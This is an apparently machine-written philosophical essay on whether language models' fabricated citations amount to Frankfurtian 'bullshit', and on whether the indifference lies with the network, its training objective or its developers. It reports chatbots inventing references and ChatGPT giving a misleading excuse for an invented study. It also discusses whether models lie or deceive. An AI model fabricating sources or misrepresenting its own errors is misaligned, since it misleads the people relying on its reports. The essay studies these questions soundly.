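# Whether indifference to truth belongs to a language model, its training objective or its developers

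## What is indifference to truth, and to whom could it belong?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People ask them factual questions every day, and many of the answers are right, but some are fluent, detailed and made up. Engineers usually call these made-up answers hallucinations. Others prefer *confabulation*, arguing that a program that perceives nothing cannot misperceive.

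Critics accuse language models of something beyond the errors found in every source of information. They hold that a model produces true and false sentences in the same way, so that even its correct answers are correct by luck. *Indifference to truth* means producing statements in a way that does not depend on whether they are true. Whether models work like this is an empirical question. It is also hard to say to whom the indifference would belong. When a person talks without caring whether he is right, the carelessness is his. But a chatbot's answer involves a company that decided to build the system, a training procedure that shaped it, a network of numbers that computed the words, and perhaps a person who copies them into an essay. Philosophers dispute whether the network has intentions, and if it has none, it is unclear that it can be careless.

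### Lying, honest error and bullshit

Most of the debate uses vocabulary from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (2005), which began as an essay in 1986. Frankfurt mainly contrasts bullshitting with lying. A man who lies about the money in his pocket must think he knows how much is there. He must also make the lie fit whatever else his listener knows, or it won't work. So he pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. An honest person who gets the sum wrong also pays attention to the truth, because he says what he believes. Frankfurt describes liars and truth-tellers as playing on opposite sides of the same game, which the bullshitter doesn't play. The bullshitter picks his statements to suit some other purpose, such as looking clever or patriotic, and neither seeks nor avoids false ones.

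One of Frankfurt's cases involves no scheming at all. Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s, had her tonsils out and told him that she felt like a dog that has been run over. Wittgenstein replied, in disgust, that she did not know what such a dog feels like. Pascal was not lying, since she did feel bad, and she had not made a slip either. What offended Wittgenstein, on Frankfurt's reading, was that she was not even trying to get the description right. (Frankfurt grants that the reaction, if it went as Pascal tells it, was absurdly intolerant.)

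It follows that bullshit can be true. A student who has not done the reading may still guess the right date. Frankfurt compares bullshit with a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy and is still at fault because of how someone made it. Nobody can identify a lie from the sentence alone either, because whether a statement is a lie depends partly on the speaker's state of mind. Frankfurt says the same of humbug, a similar but politer notion. This makes a computer program a difficult case, because its states of mind are in dispute. Frankfurt also says that the bullshitter necessarily misrepresents what he is up to. Later writers have made this condition optional by separating *hard* bullshit, which includes an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from *soft* bullshit, which does not.

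The difference between lies and bullshit also matters to a listener. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (philosopher Ethan Landes, 2025) describes a friend who wants everyone to think he has insomnia and always understates his sleep. If he claims three hours, you can infer that he slept longer. Now suppose he has no idea how long he slept and says three because it sounds low. You learn nothing about how long he slept, because his answer doesn't depend on it.

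### How developers make an assistant

Making a chatbot takes roughly three stages, and indifference could enter at any of them.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers collect an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and split it into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The network is a set of adjustable numbers, billions or more, that together assign a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. For the words "I knocked my pencil off of my", an example from Landes, a network might give "desk" a probability of 50%, "table" 10%, "notebook" 5% and "legislate" almost zero. A program compares such predictions with the tokens that actually followed and adjusts the numbers slightly to make those tokens more probable. It repeats this many times across the whole collection. The goal of giving high probability to the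 text that actually follows is called the *next-token objective*.

Training produces a *base model*, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, as in an exam paper. To write, the program picks one of the likelier next tokens, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. It produces a reference to a journal article in the same way, generating a surname, an initial, a year and the words of a title.

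Further training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with sample conversations that show how an assistant should answer. Then they have people compare answers and choose the better one. A separate model learns to predict those choices, and the developers adjust the network until its answers score well with that model. Training on people's choices in this way is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It is the standard way to train toward an *approval-based objective*, meaning any goal that rewards outputs rated highly by people or by a model of their preferences. Developers also train assistants on tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers.

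Finally, a company releases the model inside a product. It writes a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation, may add tools such as web search, and warns its customers about errors. Anthropic publishes Claude's instructions on a page called *System Prompts*, and they cover topics ranging from the current date to the use of bullet points. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists fabricated studies and references to non-existent sources among the errors to expect, and urges users to check important information, though OpenAI now turns web search on by default.

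### An article that does not exist

Suppose a nurse writing an essay asks a chatbot for a journal article showing that music before an operation calms patients. The chatbot gives two authors, a year, a title, a well-known nursing journal, a volume and page numbers. The journal is real, but nobody ever wrote anything under that title. The claim about music may still be true.

Researchers have documented this case many times. In 2023 Alkaissi and McFarlane obtained five references on a medical topic from ChatGPT. According to the summary in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), none of the titles existed, and their index numbers belonged to unrelated papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) takes its baseline from Walters and Wilder, who had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all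 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Both models are long out of date, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports invented citations even from systems with web search.

The made-up references in the early studies combine real journals with titles that do not exist, and real authors with papers they never wrote. Fabricated references also included a hyperlink more often than genuine ones did (18% against 5%). Frankfurt says that a liar inserts one falsehood at one point, whereas someone who bullshits his way through is prepared to fake the context too. The fabricated references resemble such bullshit, but the resemblance is only suggestive, since a careful forger also fakes the context.

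*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between inventing a reference, declining to give one, and naming a real paper but misstating its details. A misstated detail looks like an honest slip, and such slips were common in the older models. Among references to real papers, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number. Yet the same token-by-token process may produce invented, flawed and correct references alike. If the nurse asks again tomorrow and gets a real article, the reference won't show whether the article's existence made any difference to the answer. To find out, someone has to study the system over many cases or look inside it.

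Asking the chatbot does not settle the matter either. A writer for The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a blog on academic publishing, caught ChatGPT inventing a study and asked it to explain. ChatGPT apologised and attributed the error to its knowledge ending in 2021. The writer concluded that this admission had turned bullshit into a lie. On Frankfurt's account that conclusion needs more support, because a liar must think the statement false when making it. An apology generated later by the same process is weak evidence of what happened when ChatGPT invented the study. The writer also noticed that the excuse was inadequate, since a lack of recent papers does not explain why ChatGPT made one up.

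### Bearer, source and responsibility

The indifference behind the nurse's article could belong to the network, the objectives that shaped it, the company that released it, or the nurse herself if she passes the reference on. Readers of the linguistics blog Language Log divided along these lines in June 2024. The blog's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, by the linguist Mark Liberman, summed up chatbots as "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy", which suggests that they act for someone else. One commenter replied that only the sellers have motives, and that if they misrepresent their product they are liars rather than bullshitters. Another thought that readers deceive themselves about what the program is doing. A third likened the model to a bicycle, which is built for a use but has no desires.

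These people may have disagreed less than they thought, because "belongs to" has at least three senses. Indifference can belong to its *bearer*, which is whoever or whatever is indifferent, to its *source*, which is what produced it, or to whoever is *responsible* for it.

In ordinary life, these senses can apply to different things. A firm might pay its salesmen by the signed contract and never check what they tell customers. If, after a year, one of them says whatever closes the sale, he is the bearer of the indifference. The commission scheme is the source, or a large part of it, but it has no attitudes, so it cannot be indifferent itself. The salesman is responsible for what he said, and so is the manager who designed the scheme, especially if he could see how it was affecting the staff. Frankfurt likewise traces people's indifference to their circumstances when he explains why there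 is so much bullshit. He argues that people produce it whenever circumstances require them to talk about things they do not know.

The distinction allows several answers in the case of the invented article. Perhaps the network is the bearer of the indifference, because it produces the reference by a process in which the article's existence makes no difference. The training objectives would then be the source, since they shaped that process, and the company would be responsible, since it released the product knowing that it fabricates references. An objective is a rule for scoring outputs. Like the commission scheme, it can explain indifference without being something that has attitudes.

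If indifference requires a mind and networks have none, then the network is a tool and only people can be indifferent to truth. They might be executives who did not care whether the references were real, or a user who did not care to check. It is also possible that nobody was indifferent. The engineers may have worked hard on accuracy, and the nurse may have trusted the answer in good faith. Even then, the fabrication has a cause, and somebody may still be responsible for it, as a landlord can be for a falling roof tile.

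Whether the user is indifferent to truth depends on the case. *No, ChatGPT Can't Be Your New Research Assistant* describes a researcher who asked librarians to find a list of sources she had got from ChatGPT. One librarian, Chatfield, grew suspicious because every title contained the phrase "loan-out corporation" and many of the articles were dated too soon after the tax law that had made the phrase popular. In Chatfield's account, the researcher was a victim of the trick, and so was not indifferent to whether the sources were real. Other users are harder to excuse. In one survey of researchers, 87% claimed that they always verify citations from AI systems, but 42% copied reference entries into their own files without checking them. A person who pastes in a reference without caring whether it is real fits Frankfurt's description, and we can say so without settling whether machines have minds.

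The right repair depends on which answer is correct. If the source is a training objective, developers have to change what training rewards, because a warning label doesn't fix the cause. If the network registers that an article is doubtful but the answer doesn't reflect it, developers need to work on the link between the two. Other repairs change only the product. In one version of its instructions for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, Anthropic had the model tell users that it might hallucinate citations and that they should double-check them. A later version told it to avoid citing particular works on niche topics and to explain that it couldn't supply references without a search tool or a database. Such an instruction can keep the model from giving the nurse a made-up article without changing any of the network's weights.

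The answer also affects who is held accountable. Landes objects to the word "hallucination" because it implies a malfunction when the system is working as its developers designed it to. Blaming only the model puts responsibility on something that cannot pay damages or lose its job, while blaming the user gives companies less reason to improve the product. Whether the failure counts as misalignment, a mistake or a failure to specify what the developers wanted depends on what the system registered about its own output and what its developers meant it to do.

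## Can a system without clear intentions be indifferent to truth?

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, make the best-known argument that a system without clear intentions can be indifferent to truth. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), a journal article with the same title as Liberman's blog post, they argue that ChatGPT bullshits whether or not it has intentions.

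Hicks and colleagues distinguish hard from soft bullshit and define both as utterances whose speaker is indifferent to their truth. They conclude from Frankfurt's own examples that a bullshitter need not intend to mislead anyone about his agenda. Pascal was hardly trying to deceive Wittgenstein about her knowledge of injured dogs. The advertisers who suggested that Marlboro smokers were as brave as cowboys need not have pretended to believe it, since everyone expects advertisers to say such things. Hicks and colleagues add that idle talkers can cause the loss of respect for the difference between true and false that Frankfurt feared, just as well as deceivers can.

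### The argument by cases

One argument holds that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it has no intention to convey truths, and so it is indifferent to the truth of what it produces. If it does have intentions, its aim must be to sound convincing rather than to be accurate, because its designers built it to continue text in a likely way. Likely continuations are often true, since people are right more often than chance, but human bullshitters also mix in some truth to sound convincing.

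This argument is attractive because it doesn't require settling whether machines have minds. However, it proves slightly less than Hicks and colleagues claim. They conclude that ChatGPT is at minimum a soft bullshitter, but their definition of soft bullshit excludes the intention to mislead about one's agenda. A program with that intention would be a hard bullshitter, so the argument supports only the general label "bullshitter".

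The half of the argument that assumes ChatGPT has intentions has a more serious weakness, because it infers the program's aims from its design. Natural selection favours whatever leaves descendants, but people in love are not usually thinking about descendants. Similarly, a program that developers selected for producing likely text could in principle have some other aim, if it can have aims at all. The design has also changed, since developers now train assistants partly on problems with known answers, where a wrong answer gets no reward, however convincing it is. How much that matters depends on the particular system and its training. The other half of the argument, about a program with no intentions, is meant to apply to any such program, however it was made.

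### Lacking concern and being indifferent

Hicks and colleagues acknowledge that a rock can't care about anything, yet it would be absurd to call rocks bullshitters. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text and appears to perform speech acts independently of its users and designers. It also differs from a pen or a dictionary, they argue, because its design makes attempts at bullshit effective. ChatGPT's text and design do separate it from a rock, but if it has no mind, its indifference doesn't, because it lacks concern for truth exactly as much as a rock does.

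A system can lack concern for truth and still produce outputs that depend on it. A pocket calculator cares about nothing, and its makers designed it to produce something very like statements, such as "56" in reply to 7 × 8. If lacking concern is enough for indifference, the calculator is indifferent to truth, even though its answers depend very reliably on the correct ones. A program that composes horoscopes by picking phrases at random is equally unconcerned, but nothing it prints depends on what will happen to its readers.

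People can also care about the truth while making claims that don't depend on it. An astrologer, for example, may care intensely about getting his predictions right, even though they don't depend on what will actually happen.

The word "indifferent" can mean a bare absence of concern, which every mindless object has, reliable or not. It can mean the attitude of someone who could care and doesn't, like the salesman on commission. Or it can mean that the truth makes no difference to the output, which is the sense this inquiry needs. Hicks and colleagues can validly infer "indifferent" from "no intention to convey truth" only if they mean the bare absence of concern, and then the charge is no more serious against ChatGPT than against the calculator. When Frankfurt calls bullshit a lack of concern with truth, he is writing about people, who are capable of concern, and his description doesn't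 carry over to something that isn't.

Several critics conclude that the charge is a category error. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature forum, compares it to calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output. The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reach a similar conclusion using a theory of metaphor. A metaphor helps us understand something unfamiliar if it draws on something similar enough that we understand better. They argue that a human bullshitter is not similar enough to ChatGPT, because ChatGPT isn't engaged in any activity and has no agenda. They also reject "hallucination" and "confabulation". A person who confabulates in the usual memory-related sense seems to remember an event from his own past, and a chatbot has no such past.

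These objections apply to the claim that ChatGPT has an attitude toward the truth, but not to the claim that its statements fail to depend on the truth. An engineer can report that a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is insensitive to temperature without implying that it has a mind.

*When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* makes the category-error objection but then uses the behavioural sense anyway. It allows that a program may act *as if* it were indifferent, and compares ChatGPT with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. When asked what happened to Gaul if Rome conquered Julius Caesar, ChatGPT tended to question the premise, while DeepSeek often described how Rome then absorbed Gaul. The author published no scores, and the models have changed since, so this is weak evidence about either company. But the comparison makes sense only if indifference comes in degrees, and a mere absence of concern does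 not, because no mindless program can have less concern than another.

### Speech without a speaker

In a 2024 reply to Hicks and colleagues, the philosopher Sarah Fisher identifies a different gap in their argument. Their definition of bullshit mentions a speaker, and speaking ordinarily requires intentions. Wind in the trees doesn't say "shhh", and stones on a beach that happen to form the word "hi" don't greet anyone. If ChatGPT has no intentions, then by this standard it doesn't say anything either. The assumption meant to guarantee its indifference to truth therefore also implies that it isn't a speaker, so it doesn't fit the definition.

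Hicks and colleagues give a partial answer in a footnote. They suggest that we can talk about a model's outputs *as though* they expressed propositions, even if the outputs are strictly meaningless. Fisher instead redefines bullshitting so that it doesn't require a speaker. On this definition, a system engages in *mindless bullshitting* when it responds to a fact-seeking prompt with a claim that it has not assessed for truth or falsity. The restriction to fact-seeking prompts excludes fiction, since a user who asks for a story doesn't want reliable information.

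In her example, Fisher asked ChatGPT in October 2023 to describe the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It described a garden party in the summer of 1992, a pond probably hidden by foliage, a crowd of photographers, and Major climbing out soaked and smiling. When she asked the same question in November, ChatGPT replied that there was no record of such an incident. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun checking its answers in between, though she did not claim to know what had caused the change.

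Many kinds of check would satisfy Fisher. A second program might compare a draft with reference texts before the user sees it, or the chatbot might pass a calculation to mathematical software. The check would still count if it failed or used poor sources. Someone who believes a bad newspaper and repeats its errors is wrong but isn't bullshitting, and Fisher treats a program that consults a bad source in the same way.

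Her definition works well for the nurse's article. A chatbot that generated the reference without looking anything up was bullshitting mindlessly, and would have been even if the article had existed. The word "assessed" is harder to apply. A woman who tells you that Paris is the capital of France doesn't check first, but her answer still depends on the truth because of how she learned it. A network might retain well-known articles in a similar way, and then a correct reference would depend on the article's existence without a separate check. OpenAI could also have got the November answer by training ChatGPT to doubt strange stories about politicians. The denial would then have come from the same kind of prediction as the pond, with no more checking. We can't distinguish these possibilities from two replies.

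On Fisher's account, the bullshitting also belongs to the whole product, including its tools, rather than to the network inside it. If the company switches on web search, the bullshitting may stop even though the network is unchanged.

### Role-play

Perhaps the speaker is a fictional character. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) distinguish the *simulator*, which is the network together with the procedure for picking tokens and the user interface, from the *simulacra*, which are the characters whose lines it generates. The instructions at the start of a conversation describe a helpful assistant, and the simulator continues the text as such an assistant would. The simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, though the character can appear to have both.

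Unlike an actor, the simulator doesn't settle on a part beforehand. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and keeps it in mind. Unless it has somewhere to write the object down, a chatbot doesn't pick one. It gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits. If the user has it generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object. An invented reference may come about in the same way. If the nurse had the chatbot redo its answer, she might well see different authors and a different title, because the chatbot never picked a particular article.

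Shanahan and colleagues list three reasons why a person might state a falsehood: they believe it, they want to deceive, or they tend to make things up. They argue that only the last applies directly to a chatbot, because the other two require beliefs or intentions. But a chatbot can play a sincere character. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. It may answer that France, the winner in 2018, is the champion, which is what a knowledgeable person would have said in good faith before the final.

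On the role-play account, the character who recommends the article to the nurse is something like a well-read librarian, and she is not careless. The network has no attitudes, so it can't be careless either. Neither seems to be indifferent to truth, yet the article still doesn't exist. The network still tends to make things up, and the role-play account doesn't explain how strong that tendency is in a given network. The librarian's lines might come from what the network absorbed of the real literature, or merely from how such a librarian would sound.

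The stage comparison also has limits. Shanahan and colleagues focus on base models without reinforcement learning, whereas the nurse is using an assistant whose developers trained it into one stable role. Shanahan and colleagues also concede that the difference between acting for oneself and playing a character who does looks "a little moot" once the outputs have real effects. Unlike a theatre audience, which knows it is watching a play, the nurse was asking for an article to read.

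### Three routes to an intention

Hard bullshit requires someone who intends to mislead. Hicks and colleagues are less confident that ChatGPT produces it, but they suggest that the intention might be found in the user, in the function that training gave the program, or in the way we predict what it will do.

Indifference to truth is easiest to attribute to the user. A student hands in an essay that ChatGPT wrote, doesn't care whether it is true, and wants to mislead the teacher into thinking an attentive person composed it. Hicks and colleagues call ChatGPT a "bullshit machine" in this case because it contributes more than a pen would, since it supplies the content, but less than a person who acts on his own initiative. This account applies only to users like the student, not to the nurse, who wanted a real article and had no wish to deceive anyone.

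The argument from function starts from a similarity between training and animal breeding. Training keeps the adjustments that improve the output, as a breeder keeps the animals he likes. Some philosophers hold that selection can give a thing a purpose, as it gave the heart the purpose of pumping blood, and that the directedness of human and animal minds has a similar origin. Hicks and colleagues think ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech. They argue that if this function counts as an intention, it is the intention to pass for something with beliefs and an agenda.

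A heart has the function of pumping without intending to pump, however, so a function doesn't require an intention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the risks of treating AI as human, discusses Grindrod's application of Ruth Millikan's theory of language to these models. For Millikan, a linguistic form has truth-conditions when it performs its function by mapping onto some state of affairs. This could explain how a chatbot's sentence about an article can be false when nobody meant anything by it. The survey points out that the theory is neutral on whether the model does the mapping intentionally, so it gives no reason to credit the model with a mind.

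Imitation is also different from deception. Silk roses imitate roses, and the people who buy them know what they are buying. A bee orchid does deceive: male bees mistake its flower for a female and pollinate it, and orchids have kept their shape because bees make the mistake. To show that ChatGPT's function is to deceive people about its nature, one would have to show that such mistakes helped to shape it. The raters whose choices guide its training know that they are judging a program, so it can't have earned much approval by fooling them about that. (They may mistake confident answers for accurate ones, but then they are wrong about the answers and not about the kind of thing that wrote them.)

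Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, draws on several theories of function to argue that the bullshit charge has implausible implications. He also complains that Fisher and other critics missed the original argument or answered only part of it. On one of these theories, Larry Wright's, a thing's function is roughly the effect that explains why the thing is there. People keep using ChatGPT partly because its answers are often right, so by Wright's test, informing people is plausibly one of its functions, alongside imitating them.

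The remaining option is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We do this with a chess program when we say that it wants to protect its queen. Hicks and colleagues argue that we predict ChatGPT's behaviour badly if we credit it with a desire to tell the truth and better if we credit it with the aims of a hard bullshitter. Pantsar and Fabry object that this changes the subject from *having* intentions to *ascribing* them. Dennett would not accept this objection, because he thinks that having beliefs and desires is little more than behaving in ways that the stance reliably predicts.

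A better objection is that the stance doesn't yield a unique answer. When a squirrel digs, we can guess that it believes there is a nut in the ground because we already know that it wants food. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that a language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs, so we can't infer one from the other in this way. In plain conversation, models also only talk, so when one contradicts itself, there may be no other behavior to show which statement it believes. The invented article is equally consistent with a program that wants to please and doesn't care whether the article exists, and with one that wants to inform and wrongly believes the article exists. Even the test of prediction depends on the questions. Someone who assumes that ChatGPT wants to tell the truth will predict its answers very well on capital cities and badly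 on obscure references.

Hicks and colleagues don't think it matters much which route succeeds. They write that, whether or not the program has intentions, there is clearly an attempt to deceive "somewhere along the line", and that this justifies calling the output hard bullshit. But this doesn't settle who the bullshitter is. Their definition concerns an intention to mislead about the *utterer's* agenda, so if the attempt is the student's or the company's, then the student or the company is the bullshitter, and it doesn't follow that ChatGPT is one. There also isn't always an attempt to deceive. The nurse deceived nobody, and OpenAI warns its users about fabricated studies. Pantsar and Fabry call the idea that the developers meant ChatGPT to deceive people about its purpose speculative at best.

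### What the designers built

One could accept that the program has no intentions and look for them in its makers. A year before Hicks and colleagues, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu did so in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023). If ChatGPT reports that 2.5 billion people live on Mars, they argue, it is working as designed, because its designers made it guess when its data runs out. Bullshit requires an intention, but the intention can be the designers' rather than the program's. Algorithms bullshit when their creators design them to impress or persuade without taking care to maximise truth or logical consistency.

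Bergstrom and Ogbunu's test avoids the question of machine minds and fits the way we ordinarily call a brochure misleading, even though only its writers have attitudes. But it makes the charge depend on what the designers were thinking. Suppose two companies' chatbots give the nurse the same invented reference by the same process. One company ignored accuracy, and the other worked on it for years and failed. By this test the first chatbot bullshits and the second might not, though nothing in their networks or answers distinguishes them. That may be the right result if we want to know whom to blame, but it doesn't help us find out whether the article's existence made any difference to the answer. For that, we would have to test the chatbot itself.

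*The Polite Liar* (2025) locates the indifference in the reward rather than in people's minds. It uses the term *structural indifference* for a reward under which truth "carries no gradient", meaning that making an answer truer does not change how training adjusts the network. Whether approval-based rewards fit this description is an empirical question. Even if they do, a reward is a scoring rule, so the term identifies a source of the indifference without settling what is indifferent.

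### Judging the answer instead

Other critics, including David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025), want an account of bullshit that concerns outputs rather than anyone's state of mind. In *Output first*, a talk that builds on Gunkel and Coghlan's work, Wyatt sets out three reasons they give. First, models that developers have fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Second, comparing models to human bullshitters treats them as too human, since a human bullshitter is at least capable of caring about the truth. Third, Hicks and colleagues' account is unselective because it makes everything ChatGPT writes bullshit.

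Wyatt illustrates the last point with two cases. He asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on deflationary theories of truth, and none of the articles it lists exist. He also asks Claude to referee one of his own drafts, and it identifies serious flaws he had missed. It would be natural to call the list bullshit but odd to call the report that, yet Hicks and colleagues must classify both the same way.

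Wyatt adapts a definition of bullshit from the philosopher Florian Cova, who thinks that bullshit looks valuable at first sight but proves on inspection to be "hot air". In one example, a tourist in Nice orders the "Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and gets sardines in oil. The menu's description isn't random, since a practised diner could guess roughly what is coming, but it is still bullshit. Cova's full definition involves interesting contributions to an inquiry and what a minimally competent inquirer would make of them. In Wyatt's simpler version, an assertion that someone offers as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims.

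Wyatt's simple definition has odd results. If a careful doctor misreads a scan and her sincere report furthers none of her patient's aims, the report counts as bullshit. This removes the distinction between bullshit and honest error that Frankfurt began with. The reference the chatbot invented for the nurse is bullshit if it doesn't further her inquiry. But the journal is real, and if she leafs through it and finds a genuine study of music before surgery, the reference has furthered her inquiry and is no longer bullshit, even though the chatbot produced it in the same way.

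Wyatt also defines bullshitting as carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. In the hand-checked references from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 fabricated more than half of its references, so by this definition it was bullshitting when it wrote them. About 38% of GPT-4's references were either fabricated or real but with substantive errors, so GPT-4 was not bullshitting, even when it invented an article. The result also depends on how we describe the process, because GPT-4's rate might have been well over half on obscure topics and far below half on famous ones.

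Wyatt usefully adds that whether something counts as a bullshitter always depends on context. He imagines a model trained only on medical articles, whose developers have also trained it always to answer directly. If asked when Sally Hemings, a woman enslaved by Thomas Jefferson, was born, it is disposed to produce bullshit. A model trained on a wide range of early American history, which answers only when it has the information, is not. Wyatt grants that one can also ask what process led to a bad answer, but he treats that as a separate question. The nurse can use the output-based view to identify worthless answers, but it doesn't address indifference to truth.

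### Beliefs and intentions in effect

At the opposite extreme, the computer scientists Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) attribute bullshit to the model itself. In *Machine Bullshit*, they reject Bergstrom and Ogbunu's appeal to the designers' intent. They look instead at which outcomes a model prioritises (its *effective intent*) and how it represents reality internally (its *effective belief*). On that basis they treat AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense.

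Liang and colleagues' test compares the probability that a model internally assigns to a statement with what it actually claims. The model is sincere if its claims match its beliefs, lying if they systematically contradict them, and bullshitting if the two are largely unrelated. This makes Frankfurt's contrast between lying and bullshitting measurable. Hicks and colleagues argue that having no beliefs or intentions is enough to make ChatGPT indifferent to truth, whereas for Liang and colleagues a model needs something like a belief before it can disregard one.

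It also means the invented article could be an honest mistake. The model is wrong but sincere if the network represents the article as real and the answer follows from that, but it is bullshitting if the network represents the article as doubtful and the answer names it anyway.

Researchers infer effective intent from a model's behavior, and as with the intentional stance, different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same behavior. A statement also depends on the truth only if the facts shape the belief and the belief shapes the statement, and Liang and colleagues' test examines only the link from belief to statement. An astrologer who sincerely reports his predictions passes the test, though the predictions have nothing to do with what will happen. A network whose beliefs about nursing journals were guesses could also pass while inventing one article after another.

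### The invented article

The table shows how each view applies to the nurse's case. The last column covers a variation in which the same process happened to produce a reference to a real and useful article. The views differ most on this variation.

| View | Who or what is indifferent | The invented article | If the article had been real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks, Humphries and Slater | ChatGPT, in that it lacks concern for truth; perhaps users or makers too | Bullshit: soft, or hard if someone meant to mislead | Still bullshit |
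| Bergstrom and Ogbunu | The designers | Bullshit if they built the chatbot to impress and neglected accuracy | The same |
| *The Polite Liar* | The reward | Bullshit if training rewarded the impression made and not the evidence | The same |
| Fisher | The product, when it answers without a check | Mindless bullshitting if nothing assessed the claim; otherwise an error | Still mindless bullshitting if nothing assessed the claim |
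| Gunkel and Coghlan; Wyatt | Nobody need be | Bullshit, because it is fabricated and of no use to her | Not bullshit |
| Pantsar and Fabry | Nothing in the chatbot | A factual mistake | A correct output |
| Liang and colleagues | The model, if its claims ignore its effective beliefs | Bullshit or an honest mistake, depending on what it registered | Bullshit or sincere, depending on the same thing |
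| Shanahan and colleagues | Neither the network nor, usually, the character | A sincere character's assertion, from a simulator that tends to make things up | The same character, with a true line |

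## Is the goal of predicting text itself indifferent to truth?

Pretraining is the earliest possible source of any indifference to truth. Nobody marks the passages in the training collection as true or false, so a false sentence counts for as much as a true one. A precise version of this claim has a short proof, but it doesn't imply that the finished model's answers are independent of the truth.

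### What the loss measures

Pretraining minimizes a number called the *loss*. For each token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2, two bits if it was 1/4, and zero if it was 1. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, 2026), so the losses on the tokens add up to minus the logarithm of the passage's probability.

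Let p(x) be how often a passage x occurs in the kind of text that the developers collect, and let q(x) be the probability that the model gives it. The average loss splits into two parts:

Σ p(x) · [−log q(x)] = Σ p(x) · [−log p(x)] + Σ p(x) · log [p(x) / q(x)]

The first term on the right is the *entropy* of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The second is the *divergence* of the model from the text, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p for every passage that occurs. The loss is therefore smallest when the model matches the distribution of the text exactly.

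Suppose that 60% of the texts answering the question "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" repeat the myth that it does, and 40% correctly deny it. A model that gives the myth a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.97 bits on the answer, and no other model can do better. A model that gives the correct answer 99% has an average loss of 3.99 bits, because the text contradicts it more than half of the time. It even does worse than a model that gives the myth 99%, whose loss is 2.67 bits. The ideal predictor repeats the myth 60% of the time. (A program that always picked the likeliest answer, instead of drawing answers in proportion to their probabilities, would repeat it every time.)

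Now suppose the myth were true but the texts were exactly the same. Every possible model would have the same loss as before, and the ideal predictor would still assert the myth 60% of the time. The next-token objective is indifferent to truth in the precise sense that, once the text is fixed, the facts don't affect the score. *The Polite Liar* objects that truth carries no gradient in rewards for approval, and this is also literally true of pretraining when the text is held fixed.

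The 60% is an average over all the texts that answer the question. The ideal predictor copies the distribution of what comes next *given what came before*, so it would repeat the myth less often than that after the opening of a rheumatology textbook and more often after the opening of a page of old wives' tales.

### Text depends on the world

A mathematical argument can legitimately change the facts while holding the text fixed, but in practice the text would usually change too. If the capital of France were Lyon, nearly every text that mentions the capital would name Lyon, and so would a model that copied those texts. Someone paid only to predict the football scores in tomorrow's newspaper would still do well to watch the matches. An ideal predictor's answers depend on the truth as much as the writers' statements did, so they don't depend on it where writers merely repeat one another, as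 in the knuckles example.

The truth can be the most common answer even when most texts are wrong, because errors often differ from one another. If 40% of texts give the right date for a battle and the other 60% are spread evenly over twenty wrong dates, the right date is still by far the most likely answer. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether networks favour correct answers for any other reason, by training small networks on 5,000 mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. A network that only copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability, with the rest shared among all the errors that could have appeared. When the errors were random, a network with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. The smaller networks in that experiment showed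 no such preference.

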